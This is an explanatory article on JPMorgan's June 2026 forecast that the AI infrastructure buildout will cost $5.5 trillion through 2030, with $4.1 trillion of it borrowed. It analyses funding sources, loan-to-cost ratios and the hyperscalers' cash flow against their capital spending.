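# JPMorgan's June 2026 estimate that AI infrastructure will need $4.1 trillion of debt

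## What did JPMorgan estimate in June 2026?

On 16 June 2026, credit strategists at JPMorgan Chase estimated that AI-related capital spending would reach $5.5 trillion through 2030, and that companies would borrow about $4.1 trillion of it. This spending covers data centers, the chips inside them and the equipment that powers them. In November 2025, the same team had estimated total spending at $5.1 trillion. It raised its debt estimate because lenders were covering a larger share of each project's cost, as Estrada reported in *What bubble?* (2026), an article for *Fortune* magazine.

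Borrowing on this scale is new to the industry. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and computing companies, usually counted as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They paid for the first years of the AI buildout from their own earnings, and in 2024 they sold $17 billion of bonds. Jackson and Liu (2026) report in *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?* that sales rose to $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first six months of 2026. Spread evenly over five years, $4.1 trillion would come to $820 billion a year for all borrowers.

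### The note and how it became public

Tarek Hamid led the team that wrote the note. Hamid was head of North American corporate credit research in November 2025, according to Investor's Business Daily's *Capital Markets Not Running From AI Bubble ...Yet, Says JPMorgan*. Credit research analysts write for bond investors, judging how likely borrowers are to repay and what their bonds are worth. JPMorgan sent the June note to such clients, and everyone else learned of it from the press.

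Benzinga, Bloomberg and Barron's all covered the estimate. A Chinese news flash, 东方财富网's *摩根大通：与AI相关的债券发行预计未来数年将保持火热* (2026), carried both totals at 22:40 Beijing time (10:40 a.m. in New York) on 16 June. A day later, a longer Chinese report, 金融界's *摩根大通预计到2030年 AI基础设施建设总花费将达5.5万亿美元* (2026), set out where the strategists expected the money to come from. On 24 June, JPMorgan repeated the totals in its research division's midyear outlook, which Estrada summarized in *AI spending boom accelerates as Big Tech pours trillions into infrastructure* (2026). The outlook's title appears to be *The tug of war continues*, based on Structured Retail Products' *Resilient growth to support markets in H2*.

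The note came out in a busy week for bond sales. On 15 June the chipmaker Nvidia had sold $25 billion of bonds, which drew orders of as much as $85 billion. Hamid's team counted more than $300 billion of new bonds tied to AI and data centers since its November estimate, 金融界 reported.

In June, JPMorgan's strategists raised their estimate of the buildout's total cost by only about 8 percent, from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. The new figure falls in the lower part of the range they gave in November, when they said the buildout would cost at least $5 trillion and might cost $7 trillion, according to InvestmentNews' *AI’s $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says* (2025). They raised their forecast for bonds from highly rated companies much more, from $1.5 trillion to $2.1 trillion. Both estimates of the total depend on how much data center capacity companies will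 build, which the November base case put at 122 gigawatts, according to *AI infrastructure demands $650 billion in annual revenue for viable returns*. JPMorgan has since published a newer forecast of $7 trillion for 2027 to 2031, according to 中财网's *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (2026).

### The financial terms, in one example

Suppose a company's business brings in $300 million of cash a year after paying staff, suppliers and taxes. This is its operating cash flow. That year, the company also spends $1 billion building a data center. Spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips is called capital expenditure, or capex, and doesn't include wages or electricity bills. The company's free cash flow, which is its operating cash flow minus capex, is -$700 million, so it has to get $700 million from somewhere else.

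It can take on debt, which it must repay with interest, or use equity, which is money from its owners, either cash the business has kept or the proceeds of new shares. Say it borrows $850 million for the data center and puts in $150 million of its own cash as equity. Debt then covers 85 percent of the project's cost, a share called the loan-to-cost ratio. Estrada reported that JPMorgan's strategists found the ratios on AI projects averaged slightly more than that, with some above 90 percent. The company in the example has borrowed $150 million more than its shortfall, so it ends the year with that much extra in the bank.

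Owners take losses before lenders do. If the data center turns out to be worth $900 million, the owners lose $100 million and the lenders can still get all their money back. If it is worth $700 million, the owners lose their whole $150 million, and lenders with no claim on the rest of the company lose another $150 million. The higher the loan-to-cost ratio, the smaller the fall in value needed to cause lenders a loss.

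The company's borrowing cost depends largely on its credit rating. Bonds rated BBB- or Baa3 or higher are called high-grade or investment-grade. Weaker borrowers have to offer more interest, so their bonds are called high-yield. Bankers refer to high-yield bonds, together with loans to similar borrowers, as leveraged finance. A bond's spread is the extra yield it pays over a government bond of similar maturity, measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

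A bond sale from the same month as the note illustrates these terms. The developer Hut 8 sold $4.25 billion of bonds to build its Beacon Point data center in Texas, at a spread of 165 basis points over US Treasury bonds. The loan-to-cost ratio was 95 percent, which leaves equity to cover only 5 percent of the cost. The buyers get about $70 million a year more than they would from lending the same sum to the US government. J.P. Morgan, which led the sale, called the ratio the highest ever for a bond of this type and the spread the narrowest ever on a data center construction bond.

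Stephen Dulake, J.P. Morgan's co-head of fundamental research, argued in the bank's podcast *2026 mid-year outlook* (2026) that government bonds may be slightly less free of risk than they used to be. If so, a narrow spread between corporate and government bond yields can reflect doubts about the government as well as confidence in the company.

### What the $5.5 trillion counts

News reports disagree about whose spending this is. Estrada described the $5.5 trillion as total global capital expenditure related to AI, while 金融界 attributed all of it to the operators of hyperscale data centers. The difference affects the risk, because $4.1 trillion of debt is much safer if a handful of very profitable companies owe it than if a whole industry does, including young firms and property developers.

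The broad reading has better support. Investor's Business Daily quoted Hamid describing the November total as the cost of "building out global data center and AI infrastructure and related power supplies", and the June figure updates that estimate. The funding plan also requires borrowers other than the hyperscalers, because it includes $350 billion from leveraged finance, a market for companies rated below investment grade. Jackson and Liu rank the hyperscalers' balance sheets among the strongest in the investment-grade index.

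In August, JPMorgan estimated that the hyperscalers could issue about $1.7 trillion in additional high-grade bonds, according to ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026). That is about two-fifths of the $4.1 trillion. Other companies would have to borrow much of the rest, unless the hyperscalers raised it in some form other than their own bonds.

Still, the narrow reading is understandable. Before Hut 8 sold the bonds, it signed a 15-year lease with a single highly rated tenant for all of Beacon Point. When the tenant in such a deal is a hyperscaler, a reporter can fairly call the project part of the hyperscalers' buildout, even though the developer owes the money.

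JPMorgan's own forecasts are also somewhat hard to reconcile. Its midyear outlook forecast hyperscaler capital expenditure of $650 billion in 2026 and more than $1.1 trillion in 2027. If spending stayed at $1.1 trillion a year until 2030, the hyperscalers alone would spend about $5 trillion, leaving little of the $5.5 trillion for other companies. The two forecasts probably cover different things. Hyperscalers also spend on ordinary cloud computing, and Amazon's capital expenditure includes warehouses, so subtracting one figure from the other would be a poor way to estimate what smaller companies will spend.

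Chips make up more than half of the total. Hamid expects AI chips to grow from roughly 50 percent of annual spending to 60 percent by 2030, according to the news story *The AI trade could shift back in Nvidia’s favor*. The rest is more general infrastructure, which Hamid calls "data center box capex". The bank expects chip spending to rise from $340 billion in 2026 to about $800 billion in 2030. It also expects chips and essential hardware to need more than $3 trillion of financing over five years, which is about 55 percent of $5.5 trillion and consistent with Hamid's shares. A forecast that covered only buildings and power would be less than half the size.

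The $4.1 trillion is a forecast of borrowing through the end of 2030, and companies had taken on only a fraction of it when the strategists wrote. In August, JPMorgan counted 31 issuers in AI and data center finance, with just over $576 billion of bonds and $5 billion of leveraged loans outstanding, ANI reported. The forecast is about seven times that bond total, though private loans from funds and insurers would add to the debt already outstanding.

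Companies will have paid back some of the $4.1 trillion by the end of 2030, so the estimate is not a measure of what they will owe then. Lenders have good reason to want loans for chips repaid early, because a graphics processor may last only about a tenth as long as the most durable parts of a data center. Jackson and Liu also expect many borrowers to replace construction loans with investment-grade bonds once their data centers start to earn money. This refinancing adds to the year's bond sales without adding to what the borrower owes.

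### One bank, several sets of figures

Four groups inside JPMorgan publish on this subject, and their numbers differ. Hamid's team belongs to the research division, which analyzes securities for investors. The asset managers, including Jackson and Liu, invest clients' money. The investment bankers arrange the borrowing, and the wealth managers advise individuals.

Several JPMorgan divisions use the same titles for their reports, which adds to the confusion. The research division published its midyear outlook on 24 June. The asset managers' midyear outlook includes J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *The AI investment boom is reshaping stock market winners* (2026), dated 15 June. The wealth managers' outlook, J.P. Morgan's *Promise and Pressure* (2026), carries a warning that its views may differ from those of others at the bank and that readers should not regard it as research.

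JPMorgan's divisions gave different figures for hyperscaler capital expenditure in 2026. In June, the research division put it at $650 billion. The investment bankers put it at $697 billion for the five largest US hyperscalers, an estimate that had risen by $173 billion since the start of the year, according to a later version of J.P. Morgan's page on the subject. By August, the wealth managers at Chase, the bank's consumer brand, were using nearly $791 billion for the same five companies, a figure from Bloomberg's consensus of forecasts. The highest figure is more than a fifth above the lowest, partly because the companies kept raising their spending plans through the year.

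The totals through 2030 are closer. Seven weeks after the June note, Jackson and Liu put the full buildout at roughly $5 trillion, with about $2 trillion of it from investment-grade markets. Hamid's team estimated $5.5 trillion, with $2.1 trillion from those markets.

JPMorgan also earns fees from the borrowing that its analysts forecast. Its bankers led the Hut 8 sale and arranged $9.6 billion of construction loans for one campus in Abilene, Texas, part of the Stargate data center project. US securities rules require banks to keep research analysts separate from the bankers who compete for such business. But the bank as a whole still benefits when AI companies borrow heavily, which is a reason to check its forecasts against outside evidence.

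In September Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist on the asset management side, estimated that six hyperscalers could comfortably add about $1.5 trillion of debt. The August estimate had been $1.7 trillion. 金融界's *AI基建“烧钱”或达5.5万亿美元* (2026) reported Aliaga's remarks under a headline that gave the June total of $5.5 trillion, so readers could easily think the same analysts produced that total and the September estimate.

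## How is the $4.1 trillion calculated?

JPMorgan's published figures fit the following calculation. The data center capacity that companies will build, multiplied by the cost per unit of capacity, gives total spending of about $5.5 trillion. The strategists expect owners to put in $1.4 trillion of that, which leaves $4.1 trillion for companies to borrow.

### Capacity and cost

The industry measures data centers by the electrical power they can draw, usually in gigawatts (billions of watts) for a buildout of this size. In November 2025, the strategists' base case was that companies would build 122 gigawatts between 2026 and 2030. At a total cost of $5.1 trillion, that comes to about $42 billion per gigawatt. The November note also projected that annual funding needs would rise from about $700 billion in 2026 to more than $1.4 trillion in 2030. If those needs grew steadily, by 19 percent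 a year, they would add up to the same $5.1 trillion.

An outside estimate of the cost per gigawatt is almost the same as JPMorgan's. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), prices a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models at about $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. Such a campus uses as much electricity as 170,000 American homes. The building costs $2.2 billion and the extra power equipment $0.4 billion. The other $5.6 billion is for computing equipment, mostly about 1,170 racks of Nvidia chips at about $4 million per rack.

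The two estimates may be further apart than they look, because a gigawatt can refer to all of a site's power or only to what reaches the computers after cooling and other overheads. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus has a 200-megawatt supply, of which about 167 megawatts reach the computers, so it costs $41 billion per gigawatt of site power but $49 billion per gigawatt of computing power. In its November note, JPMorgan also described adding 150 gigawatts of power as a challenge. That is 1.23 times the 122 gigawatts of data centers, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's ratio of 1.2. If overheads explain the difference, the 122 gigawatts count only the power that reaches the computers, and JPMorgan's unit cost is about 15 percent below Van Nieuwerburgh's $49 billion.

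It takes about $42 billion to fill a gigawatt of data centers with chips once. Chips go out of date long before buildings do, and a company that opens a site in 2026 may want new chips by 2030. The calculation seems not to include those replacements. If so, it understates spending toward the end of the decade.

JPMorgan raised its capacity forecast in June, and Estrada attributed the higher total partly to "higher capacity expansion", but press coverage of the note doesn't give the new number of gigawatts. At the November 2025 unit cost, $5.5 trillion would pay for about 132 gigawatts, ten more than before. If the strategists raised the unit cost too, the increase in capacity was smaller. They can't have raised it above $45 billion per gigawatt, because at that price $5.5 trillion would pay for only the original 122 gigawatts. By November 2026 they were using about $46 billion, judging by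 the forecast of 151 gigawatts for $7 trillion that 中财网 reported.

Fortune (2026) gave increased debt financing as a second reason for the higher total. Borrowing doesn't change what a data center costs to build, but easier borrowing could raise total spending by letting developers start projects they would otherwise have postponed. It's also possible that this was the explanation for the higher debt estimate and was mistakenly applied to the total when the figures were reported.

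Timing also complicates the calculation, because companies spend much of the money before a site opens. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, which would cost $7.5 trillion at $41 billion per gigawatt. But the paper estimates investment from 2025 to 2032 at $10.3 trillion, because companies will also be spending on another 118 gigawatts due after 2032. If JPMorgan's forecast covers only sites that open by the end of 2030, it leaves out what companies will have spent by then on sites that open later.

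### Where the money comes from

The table compares June and November figures for how the strategists expected companies to pay for the buildout. The June figures come from 金融界, and the November ones from InvestmentNews and Bloomberg Law's *AI’s $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025). The debt subtotals, the November figure for owners' money and the changes are calculated from the reported figures.

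| Source of money ($ billion) | November 2025 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade bonds | 1,500 | 2,100 | +600 |
| Leveraged finance | 150 | 350 | +200 |
| Structured products | up to 200 | 300 | +100 |
| Alternative capital | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0 |
| **Debt (the four lines above)** | **3,250** | **4,150** | **+900** |
| Internal cash flow | not reported | 1,000 | |
| New equity | not reported | 400 | |
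| **Owners' money** | **1,850** | **1,400** | **−450** |
| **Total** | **5,100** | **5,550** | **+450** |

Structured products are securities that pay investors from a defined pool of assets, such as the rents from a group of data centers. JPMorgan uses "alternative capital" to mean the money still needed after companies have obtained what they can from public debt markets, cash flow and new shares. The strategists expect much of it to come from private credit, which is direct lending by funds, insurers and other non-bank lenders.

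The June lines add up to $50 billion more than each of JPMorgan's totals, $4.1 trillion and $5.5 trillion. Rounding could explain the difference. If the unrounded figure for alternative capital were $1.36 trillion, for example, it would appear as $1.4 trillion, and the debt would come to $4.11 trillion.

The total reaches $4.1 trillion only if all the alternative capital is debt. The three public markets supply $2.75 trillion, and alternative capital supplies the rest. But private funds buy shares as well as make loans, and governments, which the strategists named in November as a possible source, could help through grants or guarantees. If a fifth of the alternative capital were equity, companies would borrow about $3.8 trillion.

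Alternative capital, which makes up a third of the $4.1 trillion, is also the least certain line in the table. JPMorgan's strategists estimated what every other source would provide and assigned the shortfall to private lenders, so an error in any other line changes this one. The figure is therefore based on what builders will need, which is weaker evidence than an estimate of what lenders are willing to supply.

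Estrada reported, by contrast, that JPMorgan expected alternative channels to remain relatively small. This probably refers to 2026 alone. For that year, the bank forecast $150 billion of hyperscaler bonds in the United States, $100 billion abroad and about $170 billion from data center and chip companies outside the core high-grade market, a total of $420 billion. If borrowing followed the November path for spending, companies would borrow about $560 billion in 2026, about $140 billion of it from other lenders. Annual borrowing would then double to about $1.1 trillion by 2030, so the average of $820 billion a year is a poor guide to either the first year or the last.

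The amount of cash the owners put in affects the result even more. In November, InvestmentNews reported that hyperscalers were spending $500 billion a year of their own income on capital expenditure. Over five years, that would be $2.5 trillion, compared with the $1 trillion of internal cash flow in the June table. Some of the $500 billion pays for things other than AI, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But if the companies did put $2.5 trillion of cash into the buildout, they would need to borrow only $2.6 trillion. The strategists' $4.1 trillion estimate depends on the companies keeping much of that cash or spending it on something else.

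### What changed after November

No public source gives JPMorgan's November debt total. InvestmentNews and Bloomberg Law reported figures for the separate markets without adding them up, and coverage of the June note mentions an increase but not the starting figure. The November figures add up to $3.25 trillion if the whole $1.4 trillion gap was debt and data center securitizations reached their upper limit of $40 billion a year.

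That leaves $1.85 trillion for owners to pay. This is consistent with the strategists' November expectation that the largest part of the funding would come from the hyperscalers themselves, since it is more than the $1.5 trillion they expected from high-grade bonds. By June the order had reversed, with $2.1 trillion expected from high-grade bonds and $1.4 trillion from owners.

Between the two notes, expected borrowing rose by about $0.9 trillion while expected spending rose by $0.4 trillion. Roughly half of the extra debt pays for a bigger buildout, and the other half replaces money that owners would have put in. The borrowed share of spending rose from 64 percent to 75 percent. If the strategists had kept November's funding mix, a $5.5 trillion buildout would have needed about $3.5 trillion of debt.

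JPMorgan expected bond and loan markets to provide all of the increase, and its forecast for leveraged finance more than doubled. The need for alternative capital didn't change, which is slightly surprising because that figure depends on all the others. The extra borrowing in public markets happened to offset the larger buildout and the smaller contribution from owners almost exactly.

### Why 85 percent and 75 percent can both be right

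The June note also gave an average loan-to-cost ratio of about 85 percent, which 东方财富网 linked directly to the $5.5 trillion of spending and the $4.1 trillion of debt. But $4.1 trillion is about 75 percent of $5.5 trillion, and at 85 percent the debt would be about $4.7 trillion.

The two figures probably differ because the 85 percent describes projects that raise their own debt, while the 75 percent describes all spending. J.P. Morgan distinguishes project-level debt, which lenders expect a particular project's income to repay, from corporate debt, which the whole company owes. When a hyperscaler sells ordinary corporate bonds, it can spend the proceeds on chips, power equipment or buildings at any of its sites. These bonds don't have a loan-to-cost ratio because they aren't tied to a single project. Companies will also pay for some of the buildout without borrowing.

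The two percentages are compatible. Suppose all $4.1 trillion went into projects that borrowed exactly 85 percent of their cost. Those projects would cost $4.8 trillion, of which owners would pay $0.7 trillion. Owners would also pay cash for the remaining $0.7 trillion of the buildout, bringing their total to $1.4 trillion, the same as in JPMorgan's table.

The ratios probably come from deals that cover buildings and power equipment but not chips. Estrada's account of them includes an example of a company investing $15 million per megawatt. The property firm CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026) puts construction alone at $14 million to $16 million per megawatt for the most demanding data centers. JPMorgan's total, which includes chips, works out to about $42 million per megawatt.

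To reach $4.1 trillion of debt, companies would have to borrow for chips as well as buildings. Chips and essential hardware account for about $3 trillion of the $5.5 trillion. Borrowing 85 percent of the other $2.5 trillion would produce only $2.1 trillion of debt, so companies would have to borrow another $2 trillion for the chips and hardware, or about two-thirds of their cost. With Van Nieuwerburgh's split, in which computing equipment makes up two-thirds of the total, companies would have to borrow 69 percent of the cost of that equipment.

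Much of this money would presumably be corporate debt, because lending against the chips was still at an early stage. In August 2026, JPMorgan's strategists called such lending the next phase of AI financing and thought it could eventually reach several trillion dollars, according to 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026). 中财网 reported that by November they saw financing already moving from buildings to computing hardware.

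All of this is inference, because neither 东方财富网 nor Estrada explains the difference between the two percentages. JPMorgan may have used a more specific definition. But the pattern matches one Van Nieuwerburgh describes, in which separately financed projects carry heavy debt while the hyperscalers that rent them report little.

High loan-to-cost ratios also depend on whether lenders compare the loan with the project's cost or its value. Fortune (2025) reported that one borrower had asked for a loan of 150 percent of its construction cost. A lender could only consider such a request by looking at the value of the finished data center and its lease. Estrada's example has a similar gap between cost and value, since the $15 million investment adds $25 million to the company's stock market value. A loan of 85 percent of the cost would be $12.75 million, or about half of that added value. This makes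 the loan look safer, but a fall in the share price can erase the extra value much faster than the company can repay the loan.

### How much the answer moves

If total spending stays at $5.5 trillion, each five-percentage-point change in the share borrowed changes the debt by $275 billion. The table also shows the debt at the low and high ends of JPMorgan's November 2025 range for total spending.

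| Share borrowed | Debt if total is $5.0 trillion | Debt if total is $5.5 trillion | Debt if total is $7.0 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $3.25 trillion | $3.58 trillion | $4.55 trillion |
| 70% | $3.50 trillion | $3.85 trillion | $4.90 trillion |
| 75% | $3.75 trillion | $4.13 trillion | $5.25 trillion |
| 80% | $4.00 trillion | $4.40 trillion | $5.60 trillion |
| 85% | $4.25 trillion | $4.68 trillion | $5.95 trillion |

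The first row is close to the funding mix in the November 2025 note. Even that may be too high, since owners supply $2.9 trillion of the $7 trillion in JPMorgan's November 2026 forecast, leaving 59 percent to borrow.

Changes in the forecast capacity or its cost have effects of a similar size. Ten more gigawatts at $42 billion each would add $420 billion to spending and, with 75 percent borrowed, about $315 billion to debt. A 10 percent rise in the cost of each gigawatt would add $550 billion to spending and just over $410 billion to debt.

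These sums assume that owners pay a quarter of any extra cost. If owners stopped at $1.4 trillion, lenders would have to fund every additional dollar, and a $7 trillion buildout would need $5.6 trillion of debt instead of $5.25 trillion. This could happen with cost overruns, because a company with a half-finished data center and no spare cash has to borrow more or stop building. With the same $1.4 trillion from owners, a $5 trillion buildout would need only $3.6 trillion of debt.

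### New borrowing and refinancing

Adding up loans and bonds can count the same money twice. For example, a company might borrow $850 million from a bank in 2027 to build a $1 billion data center, then sell $850 million of bonds when the site opens in 2029 to repay the bank. Its gross borrowing, meaning everything it borrowed over the period, is $1.7 billion, which is more than the data center cost. Its net borrowing, which subtracts repayments, is $850 million.

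This will happen often if borrowers refinance as Jackson and Liu expect. JPMorgan's $4.1 trillion should mostly avoid the problem, because the funding sources in the June table add up to the cost of the buildout, and each dollar of that cost has to be funded only once.

Individual lines in the table are less certain. If the strategists based the $2.1 trillion of high-grade bonds on expected sales, some of that money will repay earlier loans instead of funding construction. If $300 billion went to repayment, for example, high-grade bonds would provide $1.8 trillion for construction, and the need for alternative capital would rise to $1.7 trillion. The total would still be $4.1 trillion, but $300 billion more of it would depend on lenders that JPMorgan hasn't identified.

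Bank construction loans make this harder to judge because the table has no separate line for them. The strategists may have counted them as alternative capital, or left them out because they expect bonds to replace them soon. If they left them out, the high-grade line shows where the debt will end up but little about who lends first.

Refinancing also makes it difficult to check the forecast against actual bond sales. The $300 billion of AI and data center bonds that the strategists counted between November and June will include some that replaced older debt, so counting the full amount toward the $4.1 trillion would overstate progress. A count based on the usual Bloomberg index of US corporate bonds, however, would be too low. The index leaves out private placements and bonds that only large institutions may buy, which Jackson and Liu say make up a growing share of data center financing.

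Counting only outstanding debt avoids counting the same borrowing twice, because a loan drops out of the total when a bond replaces it. But this method leaves out borrowing that companies have already repaid. *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* reports $576 billion of outstanding bonds, including bonds that companies sold before the forecast period began.

Sometimes new debt replaces equity instead of an older loan. J.P. Morgan notes that owners often pay for the early stages of a project with equity and expect to add debt once customers have signed contracts. If the owners in the example had built the data center with $1 billion of their own cash and borrowed $850 million against it in 2029, both gross and net borrowing would rise by $850 million that year without any new construction. The owners would get most of their cash back and could spend it on another data center or pay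 it out to shareholders.

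## Why are companies with large cash flows borrowing?

The hyperscalers are borrowing because their spending has grown about three times as fast as the cash their businesses bring in. Epoch AI, a research group, fitted trends to the five companies' accounts from spring 2023 to early 2026. Operating cash flow grew by about 23 percent a year, while capital expenditure grew by about 70 percent.

Bond sales grew even faster, from $17 billion in 2024 to $194 billion in the first half of 2026. Jackson and Liu expect $279 billion for all of 2026 and $220 billion to $300 billion in 2027. New debt equaled 9 percent of the five companies' capex in fiscal 2024 and 32 percent in the year to mid-2026, according to the data company FactSet (2026).

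### When spending overtook cash flow

The table compares hyperscaler cash flow with capex. The 2026 figures come from Goldman Sachs analysts' estimate, quoted in Finviz's *AI Overdrive*, that capex of $667 billion would take roughly 92 percent of operating cash flow. The 2027 figures come from JPMorgan's June outlook. The earlier rows are approximations, calculated backward from 2026 using Goldman's growth rate for 2026 capex and Epoch AI's trends for everything else.

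| Year | Operating cash flow ($ billion) | Capex ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) | Capex as share of cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 390 | 140 | 250 | 36% |
| 2024 | 480 | 240 | 240 | 50% |
| 2025 | 590 | 410 | 180 | 69% |
| 2026 | 725 | 667 | 58 | 92% |
| 2027 | over 900 | over 1,100 | about −200 | about 122% |

J.P. Morgan Asset Management gives similar figures, with AI capex at 33 percent of operating cash flow in 2023 and an estimated 93 percent in 2026.

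The 2026 row is already out of date. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates from company guidance that by October, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $720 billion to $740 billion. Goldman's figures imply about that much operating cash flow for the whole group, although Microsoft's guidance includes some leased equipment that it doesn't pay for up front.

Epoch AI's trend lines crossed around the third quarter of 2026, and in that quarter the four companies did spend more than they brought in. Their combined free cash flow was about -$26 billion, based on company figures reported in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

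| Company | When capex would pass operating cash flow, on Epoch AI's trends | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | already passed | not in 王's count |
| Amazon | around mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative earlier than their trends suggested, but one quarter may not be representative. Alphabet's inventory, unpaid customer bills, taxes and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of cash in the third quarter, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Without them, free cash flow would have been about positive $8 billion. The quarter also included a $5.2 billion payment toward a European Union fine, which is unlikely to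 recur every quarter. But inventory may keep growing, because Alphabet has started selling its own AI chips to other companies and has to build them before it gets paid.

### How large is the gap in 2027?

JPMorgan's June forecasts imply a funding gap of about $200 billion for the hyperscalers in 2027. Extending Goldman's 2026 figures at Epoch AI's growth rates gives a similar gap of about $240 billion, with $890 billion of cash flow and $1.13 trillion of capex.

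The answer depends heavily on the capex forecast. Around the middle of 2026, the bond manager PIMCO put the consensus for 2027 at $870 billion, which operating cash flow of $900 billion would just cover. By the end of October, 王 was reporting an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion, which would exceed that cash flow by $400 billion. The two forecasts may count leases differently or cover different companies, but most revisions during 2026 were upward.

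Companies also have other uses for their cash. Alphabet (2026) reported in its second-quarter filing that over six months it paid $5.2 billion in dividends, $12.1 billion in connection with employees' share awards and $5.3 billion to repay debt. At that rate, these payments total about $45 billion a year. Including them for Alphabet alone raises the 2027 gap to roughly $245 billion, and the other four companies' payments would widen it further.

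Alphabet has already stopped buying back its own shares. It spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first nine months of 2026. Resuming them at the earlier pace would cost about $57 billion a year and widen the gap to around $300 billion.

Existing obligations are much larger than the gap, but adding them to it would count many purchases twice. At the end of June, Alphabet had $811 billion of purchase commitments and similar contracts, of which $200.7 billion was short-term. These are mostly for technical infrastructure and inventory, so much of the cost is already in the capex forecast. Interest payments shouldn't be added either, because companies already subtract them when calculating operating cash flow.

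A gap of $200 billion to $300 billion is close to the $220 billion to $300 billion of bonds that Jackson and Liu expect the hyperscalers to sell in 2027.

### Choice or necessity?

JPMorgan's research division called the high debt levels a strategic choice. According to Estrada, companies are borrowing while conditions are favorable and keeping the flexibility to reduce their debt later. Jackson and Liu, in the bank's asset management business, wrote that free cash flow "is no longer sufficient to fund the buildout".

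The forecasts for 2026 support the research division's view. It expected the hyperscalers to sell $250 billion of bonds that year. On Goldman's figures, their operating cash flow would still exceed capex by $58 billion, so most of that borrowing can't have been to cover a shortfall caused by capex.

In the first half of 2026, for example, Alphabet's operations brought in $84.9 billion, $4 billion more than it spent on capex, yet it raised another $106 billion from debt and new shares. It spent $34 billion on acquisitions, mainly the security company Wiz, and a net $20 billion on stakes in private companies. It also put about $35 billion into cash and marketable securities, which came to $242.5 billion at the end of June. Some of those securities are shares in other companies and could lose value, but Alphabet could have built its data centers that spring without borrowing.

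The reason for Alphabet's third-quarter borrowing is less clear. It sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares, more than four times its $9.1 billion shortfall. But Rijo calculates that it must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion on capex in the fourth quarter to meet its 2026 plan. If operating cash flow stays at $42 billion, the two quarters' shortfalls will total $30 billion to $40 billion, most or nearly all of the $41 billion it raised. Alphabet could choose when to borrow, but it was borrowing to cover a shortfall it could foresee.

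Oracle needs outside money. It raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, and planned to raise roughly $40 billion more the following year, according to FactSet. Amazon is close to needing it too. Its free cash flow over the 12 months to September was -$42.4 billion, down from about $15 billion a year earlier, and it expects to spend significantly more in 2027 than the $220 billion it planned for 2026. It can draw on its savings for a while, but otherwise it has to raise money or build less.

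Meta can still choose whether to borrow. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the company had over $82 billion in cash and marketable securities when its free cash flow turned negative. That would cover many shortfalls like the third quarter's. Microsoft has the most freedom, but its surplus looks better than it is, partly because suppliers delivered some computing capacity late, which held its quarterly investment to $45.2 billion instead of about $50 billion. It also relies more than the others on finance leases, which spread the cost of equipment over several years.

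The case that companies can pay the debt down later is weaker than the case that they chose to borrow. According to 王, the rating agency S&P expects six large companies, the usual five and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029. Until then, they could reduce their debt only by selling assets or shares, spending their savings or cutting investment.

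Gupta and Roberts (2026) were more hopeful in *AI’s next act doesn’t have to choose*, arguing in August that cash generated by AI could increasingly replace new borrowing. They cited 48 percent revenue growth at the three largest cloud providers and order backlogs near $1.7 trillion. Cloud revenue kept growing in the third quarter, by 39 percent at Amazon, 48 percent at Microsoft and 103 percent at Google, but Amazon and Alphabet still had negative free cash flow because their capital spending was growing too.

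Another JPMorgan team, led by Nikolaos Panigirtzoglou, expects the technology sector as a whole to keep a cash surplus through 2030, according to Rallies' *JPMorgan Raises Tech Buyback Forecast to $900 Billion on Strong Cash Flows*. The sector probably includes chipmakers, which receive much of what Amazon spends on chips, so it can have a surplus even though the hyperscalers have a shortfall.

Whether the five hyperscalers need to borrow depends on their spending plans. All are profitable, and none needs to borrow to keep its existing business running. But if they go ahead with $1.1 trillion of capex in 2027, they will need either outside money or a large part of their savings.

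### Why debt can cost less than new shares

Tax rules favor borrowing over selling shares because companies can deduct interest from their taxable profit, but not dividends. A company that borrows $10 billion at 5 percent pays $500 million of interest a year. Deducting that interest saves it $105 million at the 21 percent US federal rate, so the loan costs $395 million a year after tax, or just under 4 percent.

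Borrowing also avoids issuing new shares, which would dilute existing shareholders by leaving them with a smaller part of the company. A lender gets the agreed interest however well the data center does, while a new shareholder gets a share of all future profits. Shareholders also usually want a higher return than lenders because they take losses first.

Issuing shares can still be cheap for a highly valued company. In June, Alphabet sold 86 million ordinary shares for about $30.5 billion, diluting its owners by only 0.7 percent. At the second quarter's rate of operating profit, the new shares have a claim on a little over $900 million of after-tax earnings a year. That is about 3 percent of the money raised, less than the loan in the example costs. But this cost rises with profits. If profits grew by 10 percent a year, the shares would cost more than the loan after three years, and Alphabet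 could never pay them off.

JPMorgan gives an example in which investing $15 million per megawatt adds $25 million to a company's stock market value, which suggests another reason to borrow. If investors think a $15 million asset is worth $25 million, the owners gain $10 million. They keep the whole gain if the company borrows the $15 million, but would share it with new shareholders if the company issued stock. If the shares rise by $25 million even after the company takes on $15 million of debt, investors must value the megawatt at $40 million, and the owners gain $25 million.

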